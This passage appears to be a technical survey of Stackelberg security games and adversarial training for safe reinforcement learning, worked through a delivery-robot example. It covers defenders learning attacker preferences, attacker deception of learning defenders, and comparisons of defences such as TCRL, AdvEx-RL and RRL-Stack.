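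$$\max_{\pi}\;\sum_\theta \mu(\theta)\,V_r(\pi,\theta)\quad\text{subject to}\quad V_c(\pi,\theta)\le\kappa\;\;\text{for every type }\theta .$$

The limit applies to each type of attacker, not to the average over types, so the defender can't exceed it for even a very unlikely type in order to perform better against the others. If 5% of the delivery company's attackers target the constraint and the company has no protection, the loss they cause is only 0.5 when averaged over all attacks, so a limit of 5.5 on that average would never have any effect.

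The objective still depends on the prior $\mu$, however. If the company limits the loss from the constraint attacker to 5.5 and then minimises its total expected loss, it chooses $x=3/4$ when $p$ is below 1/4 and $x=1$ when $p$ is above 1/4. The prior can no longer lead the company to abandon protection, but it still determines which $x$ the company chooses within the limit.

The prior doesn't affect the choice of strategy if the limits leave only one strategy, or if the same permitted strategy is best against every type. It also has no effect if the remaining objective doesn't depend on the attacker. For example, a designer could maximise the reward the agent earns when nobody attacks, while limiting its cost under every type of attack. In the original example, the company gives itself no credit for extra safety once it has met the limit, so it only has to minimise the loss from the goal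 attacker. In the same way, Ganguly and colleagues' rectified penalty stops counting safety beyond the required level.

Some limits are impossible to meet. The lowest limit that can hold against every type is

$$\kappa_{\min}=\min_\pi\max_\theta V_c(\pi,\theta),$$

which is the result of worst-case planning for cost alone. In the example it is 4, so a limit of 3 on the constraint attacker's loss has no solution. Worst-case planning is therefore useful even to a defender who finds it too cautious, because it shows which limits are realistic.

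Limits can also be achievable separately but not together. The company can hold the constraint attacker's loss to 5.5 by choosing an $x$ of at least 3/4, or the goal attacker's loss to 1 by choosing an $x$ of at most 1/2, but no $x$ does both.

Suppose the company with the three-constraint robot wants its expected loss from any attack to be at most 3. It must then check distance on 70% of trips and the yard on 40%, and can leave speed unchecked. This takes an average of 1.1 checks per trip, slightly more than the one it has. If it buys the extra capacity, the limit holds against any attacker who breaks one constraint at a time, including types the company has never thought of, because the calculation covers every constraint such an attacker could choose to break.

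The company would need all three checks on every trip to guarantee that violations never happen. If it can't run all three, it has to accept some risk of a violation, change the robot so that some violations become impossible, or stop using it. A delivery robot in a depot can stop safely, but a drone in flight may have no action that satisfies the limit.

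## Can the defender learn what the attacker wants, and can the attacker mislead it?

A defender that faces repeated attacks can learn the attacker's preferences by trying different commitments and observing how the attacker responds, so it does not have to rely on a fixed prior.

Suppose a company with a delivery robot can make one check per trip. It can check that the robot keeps its distance from people, which protects the safety constraint, or check the route for tampering, which protects the task. A constraint attacker gains 3 from a violation and 1 from a delay, but gains nothing if the company checks the attacker's target. For simplicity, the company loses 1 from either harm. It doesn't know the attacker's gains.

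If the company checks distance with probability $c$ and the route otherwise, the attacker expects $3(1-c)$ from attacking the constraint and $c$ from attacking the task. It therefore attacks the constraint when $c$ is below 3/4 and the task when $c$ is above 3/4. The company sees only which one it attacks, but each attack narrows the range where the switching point can lie. For example, an attack on the constraint at $c=0.5$ shows that the switching point is above 0.5. By halving the range each time, the company can locate the switching point to within 0.001 in ten trials. A switching point of 3/4 means that the attacker values a violation three times as much as a delay. The company needs only that ratio to find its best commitment, which is to check distance 3/4 of the time.

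Letchford and colleagues extend this to games with more actions. The space of possible commitments divides into regions, one for each response of the attacker, and the borders between them are flat. Their algorithm tries random commitments until it has seen every response, searches along lines between known points to find the borders, and then locates enough points on each border to reconstruct it. If the attacker has $k$ actions and the defender has $d$, the number of trials grows as

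$$\frac{k\log k}{v}+d\,k^2L,$$

where $L$ is the number of bits of precision and $v$ is the share of the space that the smallest region takes up. With three actions each, ten bits and $v=0.05$, this is roughly 340 trials, ignoring constant factors.

The number of trials becomes impractical when $v$ is tiny. *The Sample Complexity of Stackelberg Games* (Bacchiocchi, Bollini and colleagues, 2024) discusses regions as small as $2^{-kL}$ of the space. With ten possible attacks and ten bits, that is $2^{-100}$, which random trials would almost never find. The paper's algorithm avoids this problem and doesn't assume, as earlier work did, that the attacker breaks ties in whatever way the algorithm requires. The number of trials still grows exponentially with one player's number of actions, and earlier work proved that no algorithm can avoid this.

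Learning takes far fewer trials if the company has a complete list of possible attacker types. It can try the best commitment against each type in turn and keep whichever works best, so ten types need ten trials.

An attacker who makes mistakes can also be easier to learn about. A perfect attacker's choice reveals only which target it prefers, but how often a quantal attacker chooses each target also reveals how strong its preferences are. *Inverse Game Theory for Stackelberg Games* (2022) proves that a defender who can observe these frequencies exactly needs only as many trials as it has actions to learn these preferences, however many actions the attacker has.

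Each trial in a security game is a real attack, which may succeed. Letchford and colleagues acknowledge that the losses incurred while learning may be too great for real security use, and suggest that the method may be better suited to electronic commerce.

### Imitating another attacker

An attacker who expects to return may gain by misleading the defender. Letchford and colleagues exclude this possibility by assuming that the defender meets a new attacker in every round, or one who cares only about the current round.

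*Imitative Follower Deception in Stackelberg Games* (Gan, Xu and colleagues, 2019) studies attackers who respond exactly as another type of attacker would. The defender then learns the wrong preferences and commits to a strategy that suits the attacker. The table applies this to the delivery company, with payoffs from an example in *Manipulating a Learning Defender and Ways to Counteract* (Gan, Guo and colleagues, 2019). The attacker in every row is the constraint attacker described above.

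| How the attacker behaves | Coverage the company learns (distance, route) | Final target | Attacker's gain | Company's loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honestly | 3/4, 1/4 | Constraint | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| As if it valued both harms equally | 1/2, 1/2 | Constraint | 1.50 | 0.50 |
| As a goal attacker (gains of 1 and 3) | 1/4, 3/4 | Task | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| As a goal attacker, until learning ends | 1/4, 3/4 | Constraint | 2.25 | 0.75 |

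In the second row, the attacker causes delays whenever the company checks distance more than half the time, so during those trials it looks like a goal attacker. The company moves checks from distance to the route until it checks both equally often. The attacker then attacks the constraint, and the company cannot distinguish it from an attacker who values both harms equally.

A constraint attacker doesn't benefit from imitating a full goal attacker if it has to keep up the imitation, because it must go on causing delays that it values little. It benefits greatly if it can stop once the company has settled on its coverage, because its first attempt on the constraint then has a 75% chance of success. Gan, Guo and colleagues exclude this case because the change in behaviour would reveal the deception. But a constraint attacker may need only one violation, and the company may not detect the deception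 until that violation has happened.

Gan, Guo and colleagues prove that in security games, it is always optimal for an attacker who stays consistent to lead the defender to its worst-case commitment, as in the second row. The defender could have computed that commitment without learning anything. *Optimally Deceiving a Learning Leader in Stackelberg Games* (Birmpas, Gan and colleagues, 2020) proves a related result for general games. A follower who can fake any payoffs can bring about any outcome that gives the leader at least its worst-case guarantee, and can compute its best lie in polynomial time. One way to bring about such an outcome is to respond to every commitment except the one the follower wants in the way that most harms the leader. These responses might not fit any real preferences, which could expose the lie, but the paper shows that the follower can do equally well with responses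 that do. *Optimal Private Payoff Manipulation against Commitment in Extensive-form Games* (Chen, Deng and Li, 2022) shows that the best lie is also easy to compute in games with a sequence of moves.

The worst-case guarantee protects the company only against consistent imitators. The company loses 0.50 in the second row, as the worst-case commitment guarantees, but 0.75 in the last row. A company that learns from a deceiver who later switches can therefore lose more than one that never tried to learn.

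Even limited deception can be costly. Güçlü, Bose and Başar (2026), in *Learning under Bounded Manipulation for Quadratic Incentive Design*, study a leader who sets incentives over $T$ rounds for a follower whose type is a single hidden number. A budget $C_T$ limits the total squared difference between the follower's actions and its honest responses. They prove that the leader's regret, its extra loss from not knowing the type, grows in the worst case as

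$$\max\{\log T,\;\min\{C_T,\,T\}\}.$$

Without deception, the regret over $T$ rounds grows as $\log T$, so the loss per round shrinks towards zero. If the deception budget grows in proportion to $T$, the loss per round never disappears. The proof shows that better learning doesn't solve this, because if the leader could reliably tell two similar types apart, one of them would gain by imitating the other.

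A simple averaging rule achieves the best possible growth rate when the leader doesn't know the budget. Deception can even help a leader whose learning rule is biased, although in the worked example a small budget reduced the leader's regret by only about 0.3%. All these results are for one game with quadratic costs.

### Making honesty pay

The company's mistake in the second row is to use whatever commitment looks best for the type it has learned. It could instead announce a policy, which specifies a commitment for each type it might learn. Suppose it knows that the attacker is either the constraint attacker or one who values both harms equally:

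- If the attacker behaves like the constraint attacker, the company uses coverage of 3/4 and 1/4, as before.
- If the attacker seems to value both harms equally, the company checks distance very slightly more than half the time, so that an attacker of this type would choose the task.

A constraint attacker who pretends to value both equally must now cause delays, which gives it about 0.5. It gets 0.75 by being honest, so it has no reason to pretend. If the two types are equally likely, the company's expected loss is about 0.375, the same as if it knew the attacker's type. With the best single commitment from a Bayesian Stackelberg game, the company would lose 0.5.

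This works only if the company knows the possible types. Otherwise, the attacker could pretend to value a violation at 1.02 and a delay at 1. If the company then used the ordinary best commitment for that type, the attacker would gain about 1.49.

Gan, Guo and colleagues give a polynomial-time algorithm for security games with a finite list of attacker types. It finds a policy that maximises the share of the honest-case payoff the defender is guaranteed to keep, whichever type it faces. No type gains by lying under this policy. Gan, Xu and colleagues show that in general games with $\tau$ types, fast methods for finding a policy can guarantee only about $1/\tau$ of the best payoff, the same limit as for finding a single commitment. The problem can be solved quickly if the defender may randomise between outcomes for each type and requires honesty to be every type's best choice.

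For defenders without a list of possible attacker types, Gan, Guo and colleagues propose a policy based on quantal response. When the learned type is indifferent between several targets, the defender randomly chooses which one to steer it towards, favouring those that harm the defender less. In the example, an attacker who pretended to value both harms equally would have to cause a delay half the time. Its expected gain would fall from 1.5 to 1, still more than the 0.75 it gets by being honest.

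All these policies assume that the attacker keeps acting like the type it imitates. If the constraint attacker could switch after the company chose nearly equal coverage, it would again gain 1.5. Gan, Xu and colleagues suggest that a similar approach could still guarantee at least the Bayesian payoff against attackers who switch, but they leave this to future work.

In simulations with random games, a defender that ignored deception usually lost little, partly because some lies helped the defender and offset the harmful ones. The losses became large when Gan, Guo and colleagues added an attacker whose interests were exactly opposed to the defender's, because every other type of attacker then had a useful one to imitate. Real security problems may well include such an attacker, so the averages from random games are not very reassuring.

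The defender can also counter deception by reacting slowly. *Learning in Stackelberg Games with Non-myopic Agents* (2022) studies followers who value future payoffs less than present ones. If the leader waits before using what it has learned, these followers gain less by lying, and a learning algorithm that tolerates small errors can handle the lies that remain.

Suppose the company tests the constraint attacker by checking distance 60% of the time. The attacker would get 1.2 from honestly attacking the constraint but gets only 0.6 from a delay, so it gives up 0.6 by lying. If this one lie makes the company use equal coverage, the attacker gains an extra 0.75 in every later round. With a discount factor of 0.9, the company must wait 24 rounds to make the lie unprofitable. With a factor of 0.999, it must wait more than 7,000 rounds, so the method works poorly against patient attackers.

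### Committing to a way of learning

A defender could also expect deception from the start and choose its learning algorithm accordingly. *Learning to Play Against Unknown Opponents*, from December 2024, studies a learner that commits to an algorithm before the game starts. The learner knows its own payoffs and the probability of each of $k$ opponent types. The opponent knows the algorithm and chooses the sequence of actions that is best for it over the whole game.

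The learner's algorithm in effect offers the opponent a menu of long-run outcomes, each specifying how often every pair of actions occurs. Each type of opponent picks the outcome it likes best. The learner doesn't need to find out whether the opponent is honest, because it already allowed for every type's best choice when designing the menu. This extends the idea of a policy to opponents who can change their behaviour during the game.

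The results are mathematical proofs about very long games, without experiments. If the algorithm must also have low regret, meaning that no fixed action would have done noticeably better in hindsight, the best one can be computed in polynomial time. Without that restriction, a learner with $m$ actions facing an opponent with $n$ can get within $\varepsilon$ of the best payoff in time

$$\left(\frac{mnk}{\varepsilon}\right)^{O(\min(mn,\,k))}.$$

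This is manageable for a few types but not for large games with many types, and a key step in the method is NP-hard. An efficient algorithm can also maximise the learner's payoff against the worst type on the list.

These results assume that each side sees the other's full mixed strategy after every round. The payoffs are also averages over a long game, so one violation would hardly affect them. A defender who cannot accept even a single violation would need a different objective.

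### Choosing actions that reveal intent

Most defenders have a job to do while they learn what the attacker wants. *Strategic Inference in Stackelberg Games* (Hu, Ralston and colleagues, 2025) studies a leader who wants to stay close to a planned path and also learn a follower's intent. The follower tries to track $M$ times the leader's position, where $M$ is a hidden number that represents that intent. If $M$ is 1, it tries to follow the leader exactly, and if $M$ is 0.5, it tries to go half as far.

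If the leader stays at position zero, both followers also aim for zero, and the leader learns nothing about $M$. If it moves to 10, one follower aims for 10 and the other for 5. The leader may therefore have to leave its planned path to learn more, and the simulations show this trade-off between doing the task and gaining information. Similarly, if the delivery company checks distance 60% of the time, an honest constraint attacker and an honest attacker who values both harms equally choose different targets, which helps the company tell them apart.

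Hu and colleagues derive partly explicit solutions for both sides and prove that the follower's problem has a well-defined solution. The follower randomises its actions to hide its intent, but in the continuous-time model this randomness averages out and does not affect the follower's path, so only outside noise makes $M$ hard to estimate.

The leader knows how the follower moves and what it is trying to minimise, but doesn't know $M$ or how much the follower randomises. The follower doesn't know that the leader is trying to learn $M$. If it knew, it could act as if $M$ were different, and the leader's estimate would have the same weakness as the company's trials.

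### Exploiting an optimistic learner

A defender that learns from its own results is also open to manipulation. Kocabay, Yalçın and Akkuş (2026), in *Optimism as a Vulnerability*, study this with the roles reversed, so that the leader deceives and the follower learns. The follower uses an upper confidence bound (UCB) algorithm, which in round $t$ chooses the action $j$ with the highest value of

$$\hat\mu_j+b\sqrt{\frac{\ln t}{N_j}} .$$

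Here $\hat\mu_j$ is the average reward from that action so far, $N_j$ is the number of times the learner has tried it, and $b$ sets the size of a bonus for rarely tried actions. The algorithm is optimistic because the bonus allows for the chance that a rarely tried action is good.

The deceiver first makes one action very rewarding, in a "honeypot" phase, and then changes its own behaviour to exploit a learner who keeps choosing that action. For example, light monitoring might earn a company 0.9 per trip for 100 trips, while the alternative averages 0.5. The attacker then starts causing violations, and the reward from light monitoring falls to 0.1 per trip. If we ignore the bonus, the company changes its monitoring only after another 100 trips, when the average reward from light monitoring has fallen to 0.5.

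Kocabay and colleagues prove that under certain conditions the deceiver earns more in total than it could from the best ordinary commitment. The main condition is that the deceiver gains more from exploiting the learner than it loses during the honeypot phase. It must also know both sides' payoffs and see the learner's averages and counts.

The experiments had mixed results. Over 20,000 rounds, deception did worse on average than the ordinary best commitment in random matrix games, and slightly better in security games. In a game built to meet the conditions of the proof, the deceiver gained about 55,000 more over 200,000 rounds if it returned to the ordinary commitment once the learner stopped choosing the target action. A learner that tested for sudden changes escaped after three rounds and left the deceiver about 527 worse off. EXP3, another learning algorithm, also escaped quickly, but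 the deceiver still gained about 83,000 on average, with large variation between runs, so escaping quickly does not always prevent losses.

Change detection looks useful for a defender, but it can react only after something has changed. If the first sign of that change is a violation, even a delay of three rounds could mean three violations.

### What would separate the two attackers?

A constraint attacker can behave exactly like a goal attacker until it is ready to break the constraint. Even then, the reward may not fall. If both types would have caused the same delays, seeing 1,000 delays doesn't change the probability of either type. A long record without violations is reassuring only if a constraint attacker would probably have tried to cause one by then.

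An attacker's responses are better evidence of what it wants when it would lose a lot by faking them. When the company checks distance 60% of the time, a constraint attacker who causes a delay to mislead the company gives up half of its expected gain. That loss may deter an attacker who benefits from every violation, but one who wants a single serious violation loses very little by waiting.

Failed attempts are more useful because they reveal, without causing the harm, that someone is targeting the constraint. Suppose a check always stops and reveals an attempt. If the company checks distance with probability $c$, the expected number of violations before the first failed attempt is $(1-c)/c$. This is 1/3 when $c$ is 75%, 1 when it is 50%, and 3 when it is 25%. A company that has moved its checks to the route because all the attacks look like goal attacks will therefore tend to discover its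 mistake late.

Near misses can give an earlier warning. The company could record how close the robot comes to people, or how often it enters states where it may be unable to stop safely. An attack that gradually pushes the robot towards a violation should show up in these measurements even while deliveries arrive on time. But faulty sensors and clumsy goal attacks can also cause near misses, and a sudden attack may cause none.

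If even one violation would be very serious, the company should set a minimum level of protection for the constraint and experiment only above it. For example, it could check distance on at least 75% of trips, however many delays it sees. If the attacker turns out to be a goal attacker, the company's expected loss per attack is 0.75, instead of the 0.25 it could have had by moving its checks to the route. Seeing more delays doesn't justify lowering the minimum as long as a constraint attacker could be causing the same delays.

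## Which adversary should an agent be trained against?

A developer who can't reliably learn what an attacker wants can still train the agent to withstand attacks. In adversarial training, the agent practises while a simulated attacker interferes with it. The developer must choose this attacker's goal and strength, and those choices affect which real attacks the agent will withstand.

### The training loop

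Liu and colleagues' training loop repeats four steps:

1. The agent acts under attack. The attacker falsifies each observation and the agent acts on the false one, but the surroundings respond from the true state. The developer records the rewards and costs that really occur.
2. The developer updates the policy to earn more reward minus $\lambda$ times the cost, and adjusts the Lagrange multiplier $\lambda$ according to the cost under attack.
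3. The developer updates the estimates of future reward and cost, and the attacker uses them to find the most harmful false observations for the new policy.
4. The developer raises $\epsilon$, the largest change the attacker may make to an observation, until it reaches its final value.

The cost limit applies to the agent under attack. The attacker starts weak because a strong one could stop the agent from exploring or make it too cautious early in training.

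To find a false observation, the attacker starts from the true one and takes up to 200 small steps in whichever direction most increases its estimate of future cost (or reward), while staying within $\epsilon$ of the true observation. This takes about 10 milliseconds. Training one agent took between four hours and seven days, depending on the task.

Liu and colleagues prove that the usual learning updates converge to the agent's true reward and cost under attack if the attacker stays fixed. But the attacker keeps changing during training, so this doesn't prove that the whole procedure converges.

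### What training on constraint attacks achieved

The table compares agents trained against the maximum-cost attacker with those trained against the maximum-reward attacker. Each pair lists the cost under a maximum-cost attack, then under a maximum-reward attack. The cost limit is 5.

| Task | Costs, no defence | Max-cost training: normal reward lost | Costs | Max-reward training: normal reward lost | Costs |
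|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car-Run | 184 / 184 | 10% | 0 / 0.02 | 11% | 0.02 / 0.04 |
| Drone-Run | 79 / 79 | 24% | 3.0 / 13.5 | 35% | 3.6 / 6.6 |
| Ant-Run | 66 / 121 | 12% | 2.2 / 5.3 | 15% | 1.0 / 1.6 |
| Car-Circle | 39 / 89 | 40% | 1.4 / 9.0 | 39% | 2.2 / 1.7 |
| Drone-Circle | 24 / 20 | 56% | 0.9 / 11.2 | 49% | 6.8 / 2.4 |
| Ant-Circle | 67 / 81 | 35% | 1.9 / 9.0 | 34% | 5.7 / 3.0 |

Training worked best in Car-Run, where it cut the cost under attack from 184 to almost zero and reduced the normal reward by about 10%. In Car-Circle, the same training reduced the normal reward by 40%. The agent loses that reward in every episode, whether or not anyone attacks.

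How much reward an agent loses through adversarial training seems to depend on how close it already was to the limit. In Car-Circle, the undefended car earned 447, while an undefended car trained on the same task with FOCOPS, the more cautious method from earlier, earned only 304. Training the FOCOPS car against the maximum-reward attacker cut its cost under attack from between 31 and 49 to below 2, without reducing its normal reward.

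Two simpler defences did much worse. In Car-Run, an agent trained with random noise still had a cost of 184 under the maximum-cost attack. The other defence, built for goal attacks, penalises the policy for changing its action probabilities when an attacker changes its observations. In Car-Circle, the agent with this defence had a cost of 126 under the maximum-cost attack, while the undefended agent had a cost of 39. The undefended agent was more vulnerable to the maximum-reward attack, which raised its cost to 89, but that is still lower than 126. Under the maximum-cost attack, the defence did worse than no defence in four of the six tasks, though the difference was small in the two ant tasks. It did help in Car-Run, where it cut the cost from 184 to 14.

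A likely reason is that the penalty teaches the agent to keep doing what it would have done without an attack, and that behaviour is already close to the safety boundary. In Car-Circle, the reward without an attack fell only from 447 to 436, so the agent had probably not moved far from the boundary.

Training on constraint attacks did not clearly weaken agents against goal attacks. Under the reward-minimising attack from earlier, the agents trained on the maximum-cost attacker earned 492 in Car-Run (the undefended agents earned 497), 211 in Drone-Run (265), 548 in Ant-Run (498) and 86 in Ant-Circle (68).

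### Why the exact worst attacker would be enough

Write $\nu_{MC}$ for the attacker that causes the most cost against a policy $\pi$. By definition, every other attacker $\nu$ with the same powers satisfies

$$V_c(\pi\circ\nu)\;\le\;V_c(\pi\circ\nu_{MC}).$$

If the right-hand side is at most $\kappa$, the agent is safe against every attacker the bound covers. An attacker who wants the robot to be late, or wants publicity, can't cause more cost than one who only wants to maximize cost. So in principle a developer can protect the constraint without knowing the attacker's goal, but still needs to know what the attacker can do, because the argument doesn't cover someone who can shift observations by $2\epsilon$ or push an obstacle into the road.

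The maximum-reward attacker gives a weaker guarantee. If the agent stays within the limit under this attack, it is following a safe policy, so it can't earn more reward than the best safe policy. No other attack of the same size can make it earn more than this one does, so none can turn it into a tempting policy. But an attacker could still drive it into the ditch from the earlier example, which has a high cost and no reward.

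Real training uses approximate attackers, which can miss more damaging attacks, as happened in Car-Circle. The agent trained against the maximum-cost attacker had a cost of 1.4 under that attacker and 9.0 under the maximum-reward one. If the first attacker had been exact, the second could not have produced a higher cost. A developer who tested the agent only against the attacker it had trained with would have concluded that it met the cost limit of 5.

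This happened in five of the six tasks. Agents trained on the maximum-reward attacker broke the limit under at least one of the two attacks in only three tasks, so the attacker with the weaker guarantee produced somewhat safer agents.

The maximum-cost attacker falls short partly because of errors in its learned estimates and partly because its formula uses the future cost of the agent's normal policy. It therefore chooses each false observation as if the attack would stop immediately afterwards. This means it can miss a plan in which several fairly harmless distortions lead the robot to a place from which it can't recover.

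Any simulated attack gives only a lower bound on the worst-case cost, so it can prove that an agent is unsafe but not that it is safe. To prove safety, the developer needs an upper bound.

### Estimating the worst case without an attacker

Xu, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *TCRL*, try to estimate the worst-case cost directly. For each state $s$, let $\Omega(s)$ be the set of all actions that an attacker could get the agent to take by changing its observation by up to $\epsilon$. The worst-case cost of taking action $a$ is then

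$$\bar Q_c(s,a)=\mathbb{E}\Big[c(s,a)+\gamma\max_{a'\in\Omega(s')}\bar Q_c(s',a')\Big].$$

Suppose a car brakes hard when it sees an obstacle within 7 metres, brakes gently between 7 and 9 metres, and otherwise keeps its speed. If the obstacle is 8 metres away and the attacker can shift the reading by 2 metres, $\Omega$ contains all three responses. The calculation assumes the car will take whichever response leads to the most cost, at this step and every later one. Liu and colleagues' attacker, by contrast, does not assume that the attack continues.

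Xu and colleagues prove that repeated updates of this kind converge to the highest cost an attack of this size can cause. They train the agent to keep this worst-case cost within the limit. The proof doesn't fully apply to the trained agent, because a neural network only approximates $\bar Q_c$. (Their formula for training the network takes a minimum over the actions where the definition takes a maximum, which looks like a misprint.)

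Their main concern is attacks that are correlated over time. The attacker can change its distortion only gradually, but the permitted change grows as the distortion does. If $p_t$ is the distortion at step $t$, the rule is

$$\|p_t-p_{t-1}\|\le\bar\epsilon_t,\qquad \bar\epsilon_t=\bar\epsilon_{t-1}+\alpha\|p_{t-1}\| .$$

If $\alpha=0.5$ and the first distortion and the permitted change are both 0.01, the distortion can reach 0.025 at the second step and 0.0525 at the third, unless it reaches the overall cap of $\epsilon$ first. TCRL also limits how strongly the agent's rewards correlate over time, to make them harder for an attacker to predict.

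The test attacker tries to lower reward and raise cost together. The table compares TCRL with Liu and colleagues' maximum-cost training.

| Task | Max-cost training: cost under max-cost attack | Under correlated attack | TCRL: cost under max-cost attack | Under correlated attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ball-Circle | 8.6 | 25.3 | 15.6 | 3.8 |
| Ball-Run | 4.6 | 29.3 | 6.6 | 1.6 |
| Car-Circle | 2.7 | 2.8 | 7.6 | 2.4 |
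| Car-Run | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.7 | 0.2 |

In all four tasks, TCRL did better under the correlated attack and worse under the maximum-cost attack. The first result may come partly from a weak attacker. The correlated attacker was trying to lower TCRL's reward, but in every task the reward was higher than with unaltered observations, for example 900 rather than 760 in Car-Run. Xu and colleagues attribute the higher reward to TCRL's defensive strategy, but we can't learn much about the worst correlated attack from one that raised the reward.

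Removing the worst-case cost estimate raised the cost under the correlated attack by 2 to 26, so the estimate appears to help.

### Learning to be unsafe first

So far the simulated attacker has interfered with an agent that is trying to behave well. Rahman, Liu and Alqahtani, in *Adversarial Behavior Exclusion for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, instead train an adversary that controls the agent completely and tries to break the constraint. Their method, AdvEx-RL, then uses what the adversary has learned to build a safety layer:

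- The adversary learns $Q_{adv}(s,a)$, the cost to expect if the agent takes action $a$ in state $s$ and the adversary controls it from then on.
- A safety policy learns to behave as differently as possible from the adversary, and to prefer actions with a low $Q_{adv}$.
- A separate task policy pursues the reward. Before each action, a shield checks $Q_{adv}$, and if the value is above a threshold, the safety policy chooses the action instead.

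The safety layer doesn't depend on the task, so a developer can reuse it with a different task policy.

The method measures the difference between the safety policy and the adversary by their Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is the average of $\log\pi_{safe}(a|s)-\log\pi_{adv}(a|s)$ over the safety policy's behaviour. Rahman, Liu and Alqahtani argue that increasing this divergence lowers the probability of a violation, provided the adversary is optimal and every state has at least one safe action, which excludes cases like the fast car three metres from a wall.

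Even with these conditions, being different from one unsafe policy doesn't seem enough to make a policy safe. Suppose an adversary always steers a robot into the left wall of a corridor. A policy that always steers into the right wall is as different as possible, but it also crashes. AdvEx-RL reduces this problem by rewarding the adversary for varied behaviour and by using $Q_{adv}$ to train the safety policy. I suspect most of the reduction comes from $Q_{adv}$.

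But $Q_{adv}$ estimates what would happen if the agent tried to crash, not whether the agent could still avoid crashing. A robot creeping along a wall may therefore look dangerous even though it could stop at once. Li and colleagues' safety value, described earlier, handles this case better because it assumes that the agent acts as safely as it can.

In the tests, an attacker changed some of the agent's actions in three navigation tasks. AdvEx-RL beat seven other methods and kept its safety score above 75%. This score is the share of the maximum episode length completed before the first violation, so a robot that crashed at step 80 of 100 on every trip would score 80%. An ordinary agent with no safety measures also did reasonably well. The attacks did not change the observations, so the shield always received the true state. An attacker who falsified observations could make the shield err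 too.

A goal attacker might also try to trigger the shield repeatedly so that the robot never arrives. The researchers looked for robots stuck in a loop between the two policies and found none in 100,000 test episodes, but they did not train an attacker to cause such loops.

### Training the agent as the leader

In Liu and colleagues' loop, each policy update treats the attacker's current behaviour as fixed. As the Stackelberg leader, the agent should instead anticipate how the attacker will respond. Huang and colleagues' method, RRL-Stack, builds this into training. If $\theta$ stands for the agent's parameters, $\psi$ for the attacker's and $r(\theta)$ for the attacker's best response, the agent follows

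$$\frac{df}{d\theta}=\frac{\partial f}{\partial\theta}+\frac{dr}{d\theta}\,\frac{\partial f}{\partial\psi},$$

where $f$ is the agent's expected reward. Ordinary training uses only the first term.

Suppose a robot chooses a speed $\theta$ and an attacker chooses an amount of interference $\psi$. The robot's payoff is $\theta-\theta\psi$ and the attacker's is $\theta\psi-\psi^2/2$, so the attacker's best response is $\psi=\theta$. If the robot treats the interference as fixed, it gains by speeding up whenever $\psi$ is below 1, so the two sides settle at $\theta=\psi=1$, where the robot's payoff is 0. If the robot anticipates the attacker's response, its payoff is $\theta-\theta^2$, so it chooses a speed of 1/2 and gets 1/4.

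The extra term requires second derivatives, whose number grows with the square of the number of parameters, so a small network with 17,000 parameters has about 289 million. Huang and colleagues leave faster methods to future work.

They also change what the attacker wants. An attacker that simply minimises reward may make the task impossible, and then the agent learns nothing. In their highway task, where the agent has to merge from a ramp, such an attacker learned to block the lane, and the agent only ever drove into the end of the ramp. RRL-Stack's attacker instead maximises

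$$-\alpha V_r(\pi,\psi)+(1-\alpha)\max_{\pi'}V_r(\pi',\psi).$$

With $\alpha=1/2$, this is proportional to the agent's regret, the gap between the reward it received and the best reward it could have received under the same attack. The adversary no longer gains by blocking the lane completely, because that also lowers the best possible reward. The agent trained this way learned to merge and then move straight to the far lane. In a landing task with delayed controls, $\alpha$ values of 0.4 and 0.5 worked well, while 0.6 and 1 made the agent too cautious and 0 did not make it robust.

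RRL-Stack has no cost limit. A version for constraints could have the attacker maximise the cost the agent could have avoided:

$$V_c(\pi,\psi)-\min_{\pi'}V_c(\pi',\psi).$$

This would stop the attacker from spending all of training on hopeless situations. However, it would be a poor final test, because an unavoidable crash is just as serious as an avoidable one.

Goktas, Prakash and Greenwald, in *Convex-Concave 0-Sum Markov Stackelberg Games*, reverse the order, so that the adversary leads and the agent follows. In their experiment, the agent is a simulated car trying to reach a target while another car, the adversary, gets in its way. At each step the agent sees the adversary's move, then chooses a move that keeps it outside a forbidden zone around the adversary. The constraint rules out unsafe moves instead of penalising them.

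The training method provably finds an equilibrium in polynomial time if the game is convex-concave, which roughly means neither side can get stuck at a poor local solution. The experiment doesn't meet the proof's conditions, because the agents use neural networks and the reward jumps when the car reaches the target.

They compared this agent with one trained for a Nash equilibrium, in 100 games against each of two opponents:

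| | Wins against a random opponent | Wins against a chaser |
|---|---|---|
| Stackelberg training | 95 | 63 |
| Nash training | 47 | 0 |

Goktas and colleagues conclude that Stackelberg training gives safer policies. The difference is large, but the Nash agent had learned to avoid the forbidden zone only through a penalty, and it lost when it entered. The Stackelberg agent could not enter the zone and lost when it had no permitted move left. The experiment therefore can't separate the benefit of Stackelberg training from that of a hard constraint. The Stackelberg order of moves also suits an obstacle that the agent can see, but not an attacker who studies the finished policy and then tampers with its sensors.

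### Attackers that were absent from training

Liu and colleagues' two attackers use the same method and differ only in whether they maximise cost or reward, so the rise from 1.4 to 9.0 in Car-Circle is fairly good evidence of how an agent copes with an unfamiliar objective.

They also tried attackers that maximised a weighted mix of reward and cost. In Car-Circle and Car-Run, the trained agents' costs stayed below 1 for all three mixes in their detailed results, including one with 75% of the weight on reward. So a test on mixtures can miss a weakness that appears when the attacker pursues only one aim.

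Two tests from 2026 change more than the attacker's objective. Xu and colleagues' correlated attacker did much more damage in the two Ball tasks than the maximum-cost attacker the agents had trained with, but the two attackers differed in timing as well as objective. The correlated attacker had to stay within the same $\epsilon$, so an exact maximum-cost attacker would have caused at least as much cost.

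The other test used Fan and colleagues' attacker, which infers the constraint from recordings. Penalising the controller for reacting to small changes in its observations worked more consistently against this attacker than adversarial training did. Liu and colleagues found the opposite, so the better defence may depend on the attacker.

### Training on several attackers

If no single simulated attacker is reliable, the developer can train on several and apply the cost limit to each type separately, as in the earlier planning problem. Each type $\theta$, with probability $\mu(\theta)$, then has its own multiplier $\lambda_\theta$:

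$$\max_\pi\;\min_{\lambda\ge0}\;\sum_\theta\mu(\theta)V_r(\pi,\theta)-\sum_\theta\lambda_\theta\big(V_c(\pi,\theta)-\kappa\big).$$

The Car-Circle agent's cost of 9.0 would keep raising the penalty with separate multipliers, but not with a single multiplier for the average cost if the attacker responsible appeared in fewer than 47% of training episodes.

The agent also needs more practice against rare types than their probability suggests. Liu and colleagues' settings for Car-Run give about 200 episodes per update, so a type with a probability of 1% would appear in about two of them, too few for a good estimate of its cost. The developer could train the agent against every type equally often and use the probabilities only to weight the rewards. The DRAC algorithm described earlier similarly picks at random between its two adversaries.

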